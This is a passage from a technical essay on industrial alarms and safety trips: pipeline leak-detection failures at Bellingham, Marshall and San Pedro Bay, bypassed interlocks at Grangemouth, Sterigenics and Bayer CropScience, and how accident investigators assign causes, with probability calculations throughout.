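Real errors are also less evenly spread than a bell curve implies. The balance is least reliable while pumps are starting or stopping, so false alarms tend to come when the operator is busiest.

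### The NTSB's study of control rooms

The NTSB's 2005 study *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* examined the 13 hazardous-liquid pipeline accidents it had investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. In ten of them, some aspect of the SCADA system made the accident more severe. The main problem was that operators were slow to limit a leak after recognising it. The sample can't show how common such problems are across the industry, because the NTSB undertook the study after seeing operators miss leaks that their screens had indicated.

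The investigators surveyed control centres to learn about ordinary practice, and 87 per cent replied. They also visited 12 companies and interviewed 69 people. According to the NTSB's letter to PHMSA, many screens had clutter, poor contrast or too many colours, and some were hard for colour-blind operators to read. One company put the volumes entering and leaving each section on a single display, and its operators could spot leaks quickly.

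Operators relied heavily on alarms, but 26 of 78 control centres had no plan for reviewing them, and more than a quarter of the companies did not rank them by priority. A 1996 accident near Gramercy, Louisiana, shows the consequences. An alarm correctly indicated that more liquid was entering the pipeline than leaving it, but it came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, and the operator misinterpreted it without reading it to the end. An hour later the same kind of alarm appeared alone, and he acted on it. The company had been getting 150 to 200 leak alarms a day, and after a review it cut them to 60, which is still one every 24 minutes.

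Training did little to prepare operators for a real leak. They learned mainly on the job, where leaks are rare, and only 23 of 91 control centres had a simulator. Most of the companies the NTSB visited ran rotating 12-hour shifts, and many operators complained of lost sleep. The NTSB could not measure the effect of fatigue because the government's accident form had no question about work schedules.

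In the study, 16 of the 28 pipeline systems with leaks of more than 50,000 gallons had leak detection software, which was the first to detect the leak in six cases. Outsiders found two of the leaks on those 16 systems and five on the 12 without software. This suggests that the software helps, but if it made no difference, a split at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Ordinary SCADA readings do not reveal most leaks either. A comment in PHMSA's *Final Summary of Comments and Responses Leak Detection Draft Report* cites 28 per cent as the share of hazardous-liquid releases they reveal.

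The NTSB recommended that PHMSA require leak detection software on all liquid pipelines unless an engineering analysis showed that a line did not need it. It also called for display standards, alarm reviews, practice with simulated leaks and better data on fatigue. PHMSA has since adopted a rule on control rooms.

### Why a true alarm looks false

In the example pipeline, suppose the company chooses the lowest threshold and gets 200 false alarms a year. Suppose also that the line has a large leak once in 20 years and that the software catches 95 per cent of large leaks:

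true alarms a year = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

chance that an alarm is true = 0.0475 ÷ (0.0475 + 200) ≈ 1 in 4,200

An operator who is on duty a quarter of the time will see about 1,500 false alarms in a 30-year career and has a 70 per cent chance of never seeing a true one. Anyone who treats every alarm as false will be right 99.98 per cent of the time. After the Gramercy review, that company's operators still received 200 leak alarms every three or four days, so the chance that any one of them was true was probably much lower.

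The 95 per cent detection rate can be misleading because it is the chance that a leak will trigger an alarm, while the operator needs to know how likely it is that an alarm indicates a real leak. Raising the threshold to 30 cubic metres improves that likelihood to about 1 in 250, and raising it to 40 improves it to about 1 in 7, but detection becomes slower and more small leaks go undetected.

Checking for independent evidence also improves the odds. Suppose a sudden, unexplained pressure drop accompanies 90 per cent of large leaks but only 1 per cent of false alarms. Such a drop multiplies the odds of a leak by 90, from 1 in 4,200 to about 1 in 47. A second independent sign of the same strength, such as an unexplained fall in the outflow, makes a leak more likely than not.

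This works only if the signs are independent, and a communications fault could corrupt the pressure, flow and balance readings together. Operators who have often seen such faults have some reason to blame them again.

In the Kingman accident, one of the NTSB's cases, the operator saw an alarm for a rapid pressure change and waited for the pressure to return to normal, as it had in the past.

### The live database at Bellingham

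On 10 June 1999, a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and killed three people. The accident began with a routine change of delivery at Olympic Pipe Line Company's control centre in Renton, according to the NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002).

Shortly before 3 p.m., an employee began adding records for pump vibration data to the SCADA database. He was a pipeline operator on temporary assignment as system administrator and had no formal training in the SCADA software. He made the change on the computer that was running the pipeline, and that computer automatically copied it to the backup.

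| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:10 | The SCADA computer begins to log database errors |
| 3:17 | The operator ends one delivery to start another, and pressure builds in the line |
| 3:18 | The system fails to carry out his command to start another pump |
| 3:23 | An electrician stops a pump at Allen station after the operator telephones him |
| 3:28 | A valve at the Bayview terminal finishes closing, and the pipe bursts about 23 miles upstream |
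| 3:44 | The main computer comes back into service |
| 4:11 | The operator reopens the Bayview valve |
| 4:16 | He starts the pumps again |
| 4:29 | The leak detection software issues an alert |
| 4:30 | He orders another pump to start |
| 4:32 | He begins closing valves to isolate the break |
| 5:02 | The petrol ignites |

About 237,000 gallons of petrol flowed into a creek that ran through a park. Two ten-year-old boys died of burns, and fumes overcame an 18-year-old, who drowned. Olympic estimated that about a third of the petrol escaped as the line restarted.

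Starting another pump further down the line would normally have relieved the pressure. The NTSB concluded that the operator could probably have prevented the rupture if the computers had responded to his commands. It thought the database work had probably caused the computer failure, because the system recovered after a supervisor deleted the new records. The administrator noticed a typing error in those records that he said had not been there earlier. The agency asked the federal pipeline regulator to advise companies to test such changes on a separate computer first.

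The computer fault also weakened leak detection. The leak software ran on its own machine but needed data from the SCADA system, so one failure could disable both the normal controls and leak detection. The NTSB's later study listed Bellingham among accidents in which leak software had worked quickly, with a detection time of 13 minutes. That matches the interval between the restart and the alert, but by the time of the alert the pipe had already been broken for an hour.

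The recorded data contained a clear sign of the break. Near Bayview, the pressure rose from 215 psi to 1,494 psi and then fell to 230 psi within about two minutes. Olympic had not built a display that let the operator easily view this trend, and the investigators could not determine which readings reached him while the system was faltering. The operator and his supervisor declined to be interviewed because of a criminal investigation, so nobody knows why they thought it was safe to restart.

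### The valve that kept closing

The Bayview valve was a trip that shut off the flow if the pressure inside the new terminal reached 700 psi, because the terminal's equipment could not withstand the pressures in the pipeline. A control valve set at 600 psi and a relief valve that diverted surplus petrol to a tank should have kept the pressure below 700 psi.

The supplier had misread the relief valve's specification and configured the valve to open at 100 psi. When it opened too early during the terminal's first filling, Olympic's staff replaced a spring in its pilot valve and tightened the setting. The new spring was identical to the old one, because the manufacturer used the same part in both versions of the valve. A mechanic then tested the pilot several times, and it opened at the right pressure each time. After the accident, however, investigators found that he had compressed the spring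 so far that the pilot was completely unreliable.

Because the relief valve was not working, the terminal depended on the inlet valve for protection. The inlet valve had closed unintentionally several times before the accident, but Olympic did not investigate and correct the cause. It could have treated each closure as a warning about the other two devices. The sticking gauge at Buncefield was a similar repeated warning.

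Closing the valve protected the terminal but raised the pressure in the pipe behind it. While petrol flows, friction makes the pressure much lower at the far end of the line. When a valve stops the flow and the pumps keep running, that difference disappears. A later model of the accident estimated pressures of 1,402 psi at the Ferndale pumps and 1,515 psi at Bayview. The pipe broke between them, at a point where a contractor had damaged it while excavating in 1994.

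### The gap in the oil at Marshall

An Enbridge pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, on 25 July 2010, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. The company's operators did not recognise the leak for more than 17 hours. They restarted the pumps twice in that time, and 81 per cent of the spilled oil escaped while the pumps were running. The NTSB put the spill at 843,444 gallons and its cost at more than $767 million.

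The operators had leak alarms but attributed them to column separation, a gap in the liquid. If the pressure in a pipeline falls far enough, some of the oil boils and forms a pocket of vapour, often near high ground. When pumping resumes, oil has to fill the pocket, so for a while more oil enters the line than leaves it. The mass balance then triggers the same alarm as a leak would.

A leak can also cause column separation, because it lowers the pressure. Evidence of column separation therefore does not rule out a leak.

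A gap can absorb only a limited amount of oil, however. A 30-inch pipe holds about 194,000 gallons a mile. If the oil lost during the two restarts had gone into a gap, it would have filled this much empty pipe:

843,444 × 0.81 ÷ 194,000 ≈ 3.5 miles

Before starting the pumps, the operators could have estimated the largest plausible gap, then stopped pumping once the missing volume exceeded that estimate. A computer could also enforce such a limit.

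### Eight shutdowns in San Pedro Bay

In January 2021, high winds caused two container ships to drag their anchors across a crude oil pipeline off Huntington Beach, California. The damaged pipe developed cracks and began to leak nearly nine months later. The NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) records that the first leak alarm sounded at 4:10 p.m. on 1 October.

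Over the next 13 hours the operators shut down and restarted the line seven times while they investigated a series of alarms. They shut it down for the eighth and last time at 6:04 the next morning. Two hours later, a boat crew saw oil. An image taken at 6:58 the previous evening, from a US government pollution report, had shown an oil anomaly on the water.

The company, Beta Offshore, had a procedure that required operators to shut down and isolate the pipeline. The NTSB found that following it at the first alarm would have greatly reduced the spill, and that poor training contributed to the delay. But it also said the operators believed the alarms were false because water had built up in the pipeline, the software gave the wrong location for the leak, and the system had a history of communication problems.

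Repeated alarms are strong evidence of a leak only when false alarms are much less likely to repeat than true ones. If a true alarm returns after a restart 95 per cent of the time and a false one 30 per cent, each return multiplies the odds of a leak by about three, and seven returns would raise them from 1 in 4,200 to nearly even. But if water or a faulty signal would also trigger an alarm after every restart, the repetitions add almost no evidence. The operators needed a different kind of check, such as a visual inspection or a test of whether the stopped pipeline held its pressure.

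The leak was also fairly slow. About 588 barrels escaped, an average of 42 an hour if they all escaped between the first alarm and the final shutdown. The damage, including the clean-up, still came to an estimated $160 million.

### A pressure drop without an alarm at Main Pass

The leak at Main Pass, off the Louisiana coast, was far larger, releasing about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* explains that seabed movement shifted an 18-inch pipeline and broke the seal of a fitting at about 7 p.m. on 15 November 2023.

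The SCADA system had readings that indicated a leak but did not raise a leak alarm for more than 11 hours. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (2025) reports that the pressure changed at about 6:45 p.m. and that the output had fallen to zero by about 12:30 a.m. A supervisor advised against a shutdown, and the company did not shut the system down until sometime between 6:30 and 9 a.m.

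Published durations vary. According to the newspaper's headline, the company took nearly 13 hours to shut down the line, while PHMSA (2026), in a notice to the company that ran it, says the release lasted more than nine hours. Even if the oil escaped over the full 14 hours from 7 p.m. to 9 a.m., it did so at more than 1,900 barrels an hour, about 45 times the average rate in San Pedro Bay. A mass balance should detect a leak that size quickly. The system had given no leak alarm, so false leak alarms cannot have been the main problem.

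The operator doubted the data. That might be reasonable for a few minutes after one pressure reading changes, but when the pipeline's output has also stopped and nobody can explain where the oil is going, doubt is a reason to stop pumping. Third Coast has since added a leak alarm, with a tolerance based on past flow patterns, and reported that it was installing leak detection software for the pipeline. How well the alarm works will depend on how steady those flows are. Too wide a tolerance would delay detection, while one that is too narrow could cause the kind of false alarms that led operators elsewhere to distrust their alarms.

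### Whether automatic shutdown would help

An automatic shutdown would not wait for an operator who doubts the alarm or for a supervisor's permission. Its value depends partly on how much a false shutdown costs. On average, shutting down saves money if it costs less than the damage it could prevent multiplied by the chance that the alarm is true.

A Volpe Center study of remote control on pipelines cites 1,401 spill reports from 1988 to 1994, in which companies claimed $220 million in property damage, or about $157,000 per spill. The table below compares that average with the two expensive spills described above, using the simplifying assumption that a prompt shutdown would prevent all the damage.

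| Damage avoided | Highest worthwhile cost if 1 alarm in 4,200 is true | Highest worthwhile cost if 1 in 250 is true |
|---|---|---|
| $157,000 (average, 1988–94) | $37 | $630 |
| $160 million (San Pedro Bay) | $38,000 | $640,000 |
| $767 million (Marshall) | $183,000 | $3.1 million |

Stopping the line at every alarm would almost never be worthwhile to limit an average spill. It might be worthwhile on a line that could pollute a river or a coast, especially after the company has cut its false alarms. The NTSB similarly notes that one false shutdown costs little compared with a large spill, but that the costs add up as false alarms multiply.

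False shutdowns can also be dangerous. At Bellingham an automatic valve closed while pumps were still pushing petrol towards it, and the pressure burst the pipe. A leak trip should therefore stop the pumps first and close the valves in an order that does not trap high pressure. When the pipeline restarts after a shutdown, changing pressures and possibly gaps in the liquid make the next leak alarm harder to interpret.

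At Main Pass, a trip that responded to low pressure or missing output could have saved most of the oil. In the other three accidents, the pipelines stopped but operators restarted them. Bellingham's pumps shut down within minutes of the break, Marshall's line was already shutting down when it burst, and the operators in San Pedro Bay stopped theirs repeatedly. A trip would have achieved little in those cases without a separate safeguard on restarting.

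One candidate is a pressure test. With the pumps off and the valves closed, even a small leak lowers the pressure in a full pipeline noticeably. In the example, a leak of 10 cubic metres an hour is too small for the hourly balance, but in a closed line it would initially cause this fall:

Δp = K × ΔV / V = 15,000 × 10 ÷ 20,000 = 7.5 bar an hour

The control system could keep the pumps from restarting until the pressure had held steady for a set time. This test must allow for temperature, because cooling by 1°C can lower the pressure in a closed oil line by more than 10 bar. It also works poorly if the liquid already has a gap in it, since vapour expands to replace what leaks out and keeps the pressure nearly constant. In that case the company could send somebody to inspect the line before restarting it.

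## Alarms and trips that were bypassed or out of service

Pipeline operators who received too many false alarms learned to doubt them. Staff at other sites switched off safeguards that gave false alarms or unwanted trips, sometimes for years. Someone at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland disconnected a trip in about 1982, and in 1987 the vessel it was meant to protect exploded and killed a man.

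### How safeguards come to be out of service

An alarm or trip may be unavailable because staff bypassed it for a planned task, inhibited it after repeated false alarms, never repaired it after it failed, or never put it into service. Different people know that it is unavailable in each case.

Staff usually know more about a bypass for a planned task than about any other kind. For example, calibrating a level sensor could trip the plant by accident, so the operator and supervisor agree to bypass the trip for an hour. If the job overruns into the next shift, the new crew inherits the bypass and may not know the conditions for removing it. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) describes how easily temporary arrangements outlast their purpose. As a risk engineer for the insurer Swiss Re, he was often told that a hose was temporary, then found that it had been in place for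 months.

Operators know when an alarm has been inhibited because of false alarms, but managers may assume that it still works. Because the inhibition is not tied to a job, it has no set end. Inhibiting the alarm also stops the nuisance, so there is little pressure to repair the fault that caused it.

Technicians and operators generally know about a failed safeguard too, but the plant may keep running while the repair waits for a shutdown or a spare part. Texas City ran with an inaccurate level transmitter, and Buncefield ran with no working high-level switch on a tank next to Tank 912. New operators then learn the job without the safeguard.

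Few people may realize that a safeguard never entered service, because it appears on the drawings and nobody could have noticed it stop working. Only a test of the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, is likely to reveal the problem.

### What a bypass does to the probability of failure

A bypassed trip fails on every demand. If b is the fraction of time for which it is bypassed, and demands are spread evenly through the year, then:

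effective PFD = b + (1 − b) × PFD

For a trip with a PFD of 0.01 that is bypassed 5 per cent of the time, or 18 days a year, this gives:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

The example tank would overflow about once in 1,700 years instead of once in 10,000. More frequent testing would hardly help, because even if it halved the equipment's PFD to 0.005, the effective PFD would still be about 0.055. Less than four days of bypass a year is enough to double the original PFD of 0.01.

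The result is worse if the bypasses coincide with start-ups, when levels, temperatures and flows are changing and demands are more frequent. At Texas City, for example, the level usually went out of range during start-ups. Suppose the trip is bypassed only during start-ups, and demands are r times as frequent then as in normal operation. The share of demands that occur during a bypass is:

s = r × b / (r × b + 1 − b)

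This share replaces b in the first formula. In the table, the trip is still bypassed 5 per cent of the time, and the tank's total demand rate is still 0.01 a year.

| Demand rate in start-ups compared with normal operation | Share of demands during a bypass | Effective PFD | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 0.06 | 1,700 years |
| 5 times | 21% | 0.22 | 460 years |
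| 10 times | 34% | 0.35 | 280 years |
| 20 times | 51% | 0.52 | 190 years |

In the last row, the trip is in service 95 per cent of the time and still fails on more than half of its demands.

### The disconnected trip at Grangemouth

Grangemouth's hydrocracker used high-pressure hydrogen to turn waxy oil into lighter products. Liquid and gas from its reactors entered a separator at 155 bar. The liquid then flowed through control valves into a second separator, which normally ran at 9 bar. Liquid in the bottom of the first separator kept gas from flowing into the second. If that liquid drained away, gas at 155 bar could enter the second separator, which was designed for 10.7 bar.

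Two float switches were supposed to detect an extra-low level and close both control valves. HSE's report, *The Fires and Explosion at BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery Ltd*, found that neither valve could respond. The wiring to one valve's trip had been disconnected about five years earlier. A fire had damaged the other valve's trip in 1986, and the refinery had removed and bypassed it.

The wiring design made the first disconnection easy to overlook. The trip needed an electric current to close that valve, so with the wiring disconnected the valve still worked normally under the operator's control. Cutting the current to the other valve's trip would have closed that valve at once.

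HSE gives three possible reasons for the disconnection. Staff may have thought the trip protected only a turbine that the refinery had removed in the 1970s. Swirling liquid often set off the trip falsely, which interrupted production. Operators also wanted to drain the vessel below the trip level before shutdowns. *Explosion and fire refinery*, an entry in the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's European accident database, attributes the disconnection to false trips, but the British evidence doesn't settle which reason is correct. *The Human Factor in Safe Plant Operation*, a paper by the HSE inspector Wilson, reports that investigators found no record of the change, its approval or the reasons for it. A handwritten note on a wiring plan described the trip as "disconnected temporarily".

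A 1975 audit had found that the trip was critical because the second vessel's relief valve was too small to cope with escaping high-pressure gas. In 1980 a contractor reviewed the relief valves, assumed that the trip would work and recommended no extra capacity. Disconnecting the trip therefore left the vessel without adequate protection from this gas.

At about 1:30 a.m. on 22 March 1987, a high-temperature trip shut the hydrocracker down. The crew found no overheating, judged the trip false and overrode it to get hydrogen circulating again. They then kept the unit on standby with no fresh feed. By 6:20 the level in the first separator had fallen far enough to set off the ordinary low-level alarm, which the operator acknowledged.

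He mistrusted the float gauge because wax sometimes blocked it. A second gauge, which used a radioactive source, seemed to show a steady 10 per cent, but its chart pen was offset, so zero appeared as 10. This gauge covered only the middle of the vessel's range. A true reading of 10 per cent would have meant about 22,000 litres of liquid, but the vessel held less than 16,800 and was draining.

At 7 a.m. the second separator burst at about 50 bar. The explosion killed a contractor and threw a fragment of nearly 3 tonnes a kilometre. Six operators having breakfast in a nearby building escaped unhurt, partly because the vessel had split underneath and directed the blast downwards.

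A supervisor who entered the control room afterwards found one valve's controller on manual and fully open. Operators denied doing anything that could explain the accident, and two altered the controls before HSE inspectors saw them. Somebody may have opened the valve to clear wax from the pipes, a practice that supervisors allowed even though it meant bypassing the trip. About two years earlier, gas had surged into the second vessel and lifted its relief valve. An operator closed the control valve in time, and nobody reported the incident to management.

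HSE calculated that the relief valve could prevent a burst only if the control valve was less than 40 per cent open. At larger openings, once the liquid had gone, the pressure could reach 50 bar in as little as 22 seconds. An operator would have had almost no time to recognise the danger and act, so the control valve had to close automatically while there was still liquid above it.

Reconnecting the wiring might not have been enough, because investigators later found signs that one float switch was wrongly assembled and that the pipe to the other was blocked. The extra-low alarm lamp had been lit for months, and operators ignored it as false until its bulbs failed. But a connected trip would probably have exposed at least some of these faults, because a continuous extra-low signal would have held the valves shut and stopped production until somebody repaired the switches.

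Many operators knew the trip did not work. The refinery's senior instrument engineer had mentioned the disconnection in a 1985 memo, but nobody followed it up. The plant's drawings still showed the trip, and Wilson doubts a routine inspection would have found the problem.

### A password at Sterigenics

The Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that can burn at concentrations above 2.6 per cent in air. At the end of each cycle, a pump removed more than half of the gas from the chamber. The control system then rinsed the chamber repeatedly with nitrogen or air, a step called gas washing. Finally, an operator opened the door slightly, and the ventilation system drew the remaining traces to an oxidiser, which destroyed them with a flame and a catalyst.

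On 19 August 2004, two technicians were looking for a fault in one chamber's gas injection. Their last test used 125 pounds of ethylene oxide but no medical products. They thought that the pump had removed all the gas and that the washes only removed gas from products, so they asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes. The supervisor agreed and gave one of them the password to advance the cycle.

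According to CSB (2006), the pump removed only 55 to 60 per cent of the gas. At the higher figure, this would have been left in the chamber:

125 × 0.4 = 50 pounds

When the technician opened the door, gas reached the oxidiser and ignited. The flame travelled back through the duct, and the chamber exploded. Gas alarms near the chamber had sounded, but too late for anyone to shut down the oxidiser. Flying glass from the control room windows injured four people.

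The ventilation system had a backup, which mixed each part of chamber gas with four parts of air. The CSB estimated that the chamber contained about 18 per cent ethylene oxide, so dilution would have reduced it to:

18 ÷ 5 = 3.6 per cent

This was still enough to burn. The designers had assumed the washes would always come first and had sized the dilution for small upsets.

No instrument measured the concentration of gas in the chamber, so the technicians had no gas interlock to override. The door's interlocks depended on pressure and an inflated seal, and a password could override both. The password limited who could skip the washes, but the people who used it had no reading to show whether the gas had gone. Of the ten employees the CSB interviewed, only managers and senior engineers understood that washing was essential even when the chamber held no products.

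After a similar explosion at the company's Vernon plant in 1997, company investigators had recommended chamber monitors linked to an alert system at all its sites, but the Ontario plant still had none seven years later.

The washes were skipped only minutes before the explosion, so a count of bypass hours would have made the risk look negligible. But skipping them left the chamber full of explosive gas, so the bypass itself created the need for protection.

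### A start-up without interlocks at Bayer CropScience

Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had the kind of process interlock that Sterigenics lacked. Its residue treater broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Because the reaction gives off heat, operators were supposed to fill the treater to about 30 per cent with clean solvent and heat it before adding any waste. At the normal temperature of 135°C, methomyl broke down soon after it entered, but in a cold treater it would accumulate and could then react all at once as the treater warmed.

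The written procedure warned of a runaway reaction if somebody heated a mixture containing more than 1.3 per cent methomyl. The waste could contain up to 22 per cent. If the 4,500-gallon vessel held 1,350 gallons of cold, clean solvent, and the two liquids had the same density, the amount of waste x needed to reach the limit would be:

22 × x = 1.3 × (1,350 + x), so x ≈ 85 gallons

Without the clean solvent, even the first few gallons would have been far above it.

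CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) found that the operators bypassed safety devices and fed the vessel before filling it with solvent and heating it. Two safety interlocks were designed to keep the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough and its pressure was below a limit, and a third required the liquid to be circulating.

It was the unit's first start-up with a new distributed control system and a new residue treater. Engineers had not checked all the controls, and the operators were using an unapproved draft of the procedure. The operators did not know that equipment faults upstream had left far more methomyl than usual in the waste. Managers had set no deadline, but stocks of methomyl were running low.

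On the evening of 28 August 2008, the control room sent two workers to find out why the pressure was rising. The vessel exploded at about 10:35 p.m. One worker died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Officials advised more than 40,000 people to stay indoors.

A working temperature interlock would probably have prevented this sequence by keeping the feed out of the cold vessel, but it might not have made the start-up safe. The cooling system could remove the heat only while the average methomyl concentration in the vessel stayed below about 0.5 per cent, and the interlock did not measure that concentration.

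Bypassing the interlocks required a password that the console operators were not supposed to have, and the control system displayed the interlocks' status in colour, but neither measure kept the interlocks in service. Staff could not tell the CSB who had decided to feed an empty, unheated vessel.

### The silent alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil from a well in the Gulf of Mexico surged up to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and the rig sank two days later. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the general alarm had been inhibited. Claims Journal (2010) quotes him as saying that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. PBS's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* reports that the alarm had been disabled for a year.

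Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the arrangement was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice. In Stabroek News' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), the company says the rig's hundreds of individual fire and gas alarms were in good condition, monitored from the bridge and not bypassed. This could be consistent with Williams's account, since working detectors can signal the bridge while the general alarm stays silent until somebody sounds it. But the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that several gas detectors were bypassed or not working, which contradicts the company.

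The silent alarm probably made little difference to the number of deaths. All 11 victims were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits (the tanks of drilling fluid). The drilling crew already knew about the blowout, and the U.S. Coast Guard believes those around the drill floor suffered fatal injuries in the first explosions. An earlier siren might have helped people in the mud pits, if they had time to escape. The crew warned people elsewhere on the rig by loudspeaker, and 115 people escaped.

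The failure to shut down the engines may have mattered more. Gas detectors at critical points, including the ventilation inlets, raised alarms on the bridge, but they did not automatically stop the engines or the air flowing into the engine rooms. Nobody on the bridge stopped either by hand, and the crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engines, the more violent of the two. It would not have stopped the blowout or removed the possible ignition sources on the drill floor.

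### Reasons for a bypass and better ways to meet them

Operators often have understandable reasons for wanting to bypass a safeguard, such as a trip that keeps stopping the plant for no reason. The lasting remedy is to repair or redesign the trip. At Grangemouth, HSE recommended heating or widening the small pipes to the level instruments so that wax would not block them. A plant can also use three sensors and trip when any two detect a dangerous condition, so that one faulty sensor neither stops production nor disables the trip.

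Some equipment cannot start with every trip active. For example, a low-flow trip would stop a pump before it had produced any flow. Designers can allow for this with a bypass that ends automatically after a few seconds or once flow is established, so operators don't have to remember to remove it.

People on a rig work at all hours and need to be able to sleep. When a single detector registers gas, the control system could wake only those who have to investigate, and sound the general alarm if a second detector confirms the gas or nobody responds quickly.

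When staff still need a bypass, the person who authorises it must understand the hazard as well as have the password, as the Sterigenics accident shows. Clarke recommends more senior oversight for more important safeguards, but warns that staff will avoid a system that is too cumbersome. If only the plant manager can sign, staff may make changes unofficially at night or at weekends. He suggests a simpler emergency approval, followed by the normal review, usually within 24 hours.

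Each bypass should also have a start and an end date. Clarke says that temporary changes typically have a limit of 30 days, and that after three months they are no longer temporary. Thirty days is a long time for a bypassed trip, because one such bypass a year raises the trip's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.01 to about 0.09. A time limit ensures that somebody reconsiders the bypass, but the plant needs other protection until then.

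A substitute safeguard can provide it. Suppose the plant assigns somebody to watch the tank's level and stop the flow by hand whenever the trip is bypassed, and this person fails one time in ten. For a trip bypassed 5 per cent of the time, the combined PFD is:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.015

That is much better than 0.06, provided demands are no more frequent during the bypass. The person also needs a separate level reading and no other duties. Otherwise, the mistake that creates the demand could make the substitute fail too. Sometimes the best substitute is to stop a hazardous activity. Clarke gives the example of banning welding and similar work on an offshore platform while a fire pump is out of service.

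A register that everyone can see helps the next shift find out what is bypassed and why. It should also show which safeguards protect against the same accident, since two bypasses that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together. One of Clarke's clients mapped its safeguards this way so it could immediately identify any further bypass as unacceptable.

Managers can use the register to estimate the risk. If a plant has 400 trips and on average 12 are bypassed, the average trip is out of service 3 per cent of the time. If the equipment itself has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, the effective PFD is about 0.04. A single trip could be disconnected for years with little effect on the average, so managers also need to know how many bypasses are overdue and how old the oldest is.

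### How common long-standing bypasses are

There is little evidence on how often alarms and trips are bypassed or left out of service. After nearly 25 years of visiting industrial sites, Clarke doubts that any part of process safety is abused more often than management of change, with the possible exception of work permits, but he gives no counts of bypasses. The French Ministry of Ecology cites a 2001 survey of 192 sites in which 95 per cent described sensor malfunctions during operation as unusual or quite rare. That figure concerns how often sensors fail, not how long they stay broken or how often staff bypass a working trip.

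Accident reports record some very long bypasses, including one of five years at Grangemouth. But investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so they cannot tell how many plants run with similar bypasses and have no accident. Companies could publish figures from their bypass registers, although these would leave out any trip that somebody had disconnected without recording it.

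## What investigators concluded about automation

After an accident, investigators must decide which of many contributing faults to call the cause, and they have reached very different answers even when they agreed on the facts. The choice matters because an inquiry that blames an operator tends to recommend discipline or training, while one that blames the lack of an automatic shutdown recommends adding one.

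### Operators, designers and managers

Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor at Three Mile Island, maintained that its equipment had worked well enough and that the operators caused the damage by cutting back the injection of cooling water. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, sued Babcock & Wilcox for failing to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse, and in 1983 the companies settled for rebates worth about $37 million.

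The Kemeny Commission wrote that the equipment at Three Mile Island was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It used "people-related" problems to mean the failings of everyone who built, ran and regulated the plant, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

BP's interim report on the Texas City explosion, published in May 2005, said the explosion would not have happened if supervisors and operators had followed the start-up procedure or corrected their mistakes sooner. The company announced disciplinary action. BP's final report that December found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk. It added poor communication, unclear responsibilities and weak awareness of hazards to the causes, but still focused mainly on the refinery.

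The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". BP had ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed spending in 1999, after which the refinery reduced the area's console operators from two to one. In 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A hazard review that year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but the refinery never provided one. By the day of the accident, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

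These facts make mistakes more likely, but they don't prove that the staffing cuts caused this one. The same unit was also overfilled in 1994, before BP halved the staffing. The stronger evidence against BP's first account is that most earlier start-ups had also departed from the procedure. Disciplining one crew will not stop other crews from departing from the procedure if many already do.

### Hindsight and the purpose of an inquiry

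People who know how something ended tend to think the ending was likely. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), using an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Readers who believed the British had won gave it 57 per cent, although both groups had the same account of the events leading up to the result.

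An investigator at Texas City knows that the tower held 158 feet of liquid. The crew knew that the level had gone out of range in 14 earlier start-ups since 2000 without a disaster. That record was less reassuring than it must have felt. If each of those start-ups had carried a 19 per cent chance of disaster, all 14 would still have ended safely about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.19)¹⁴ ≈ 0.05

So the crew had a poor basis for confidence, but an investigator who calls the outcome obvious is also wrong.

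An inquiry's purpose affects how far back investigators trace an accident's causes. Jordan Barab, a former official of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), makes this point in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). He says OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency mainly ask whether a company broke existing rules, while the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can also pursue causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue.

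Investigators looking for violations have little reason to ask whether the rules were good enough. A company investigating its own accident can change itself but not its regulator, and may have to consider how its findings will look in court. US law keeps the CSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives the agency more freedom. Criminal cases can restrict an investigation, as at Bellingham, where the pipeline operator declined to be interviewed.

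The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop tracing causes when they reach a familiar one they know how to fix. At Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox traced the causes only as far as the operators, and the plant's owner only as far as Babcock & Wilcox, so neither company traced them to itself.

Part of the dispute over causes has no factual answer, because one accident can have several necessary causes. At Texas City, a properly set outlet valve, an automatic shutdown on high liquid level or trailers parked further away would each have prevented most of the deaths. A court may reasonably ask who broke a duty, but asking which change would protect the most crews, including tired and badly trained ones, is more useful for preventing the next accident.

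### Which recommendations became binding

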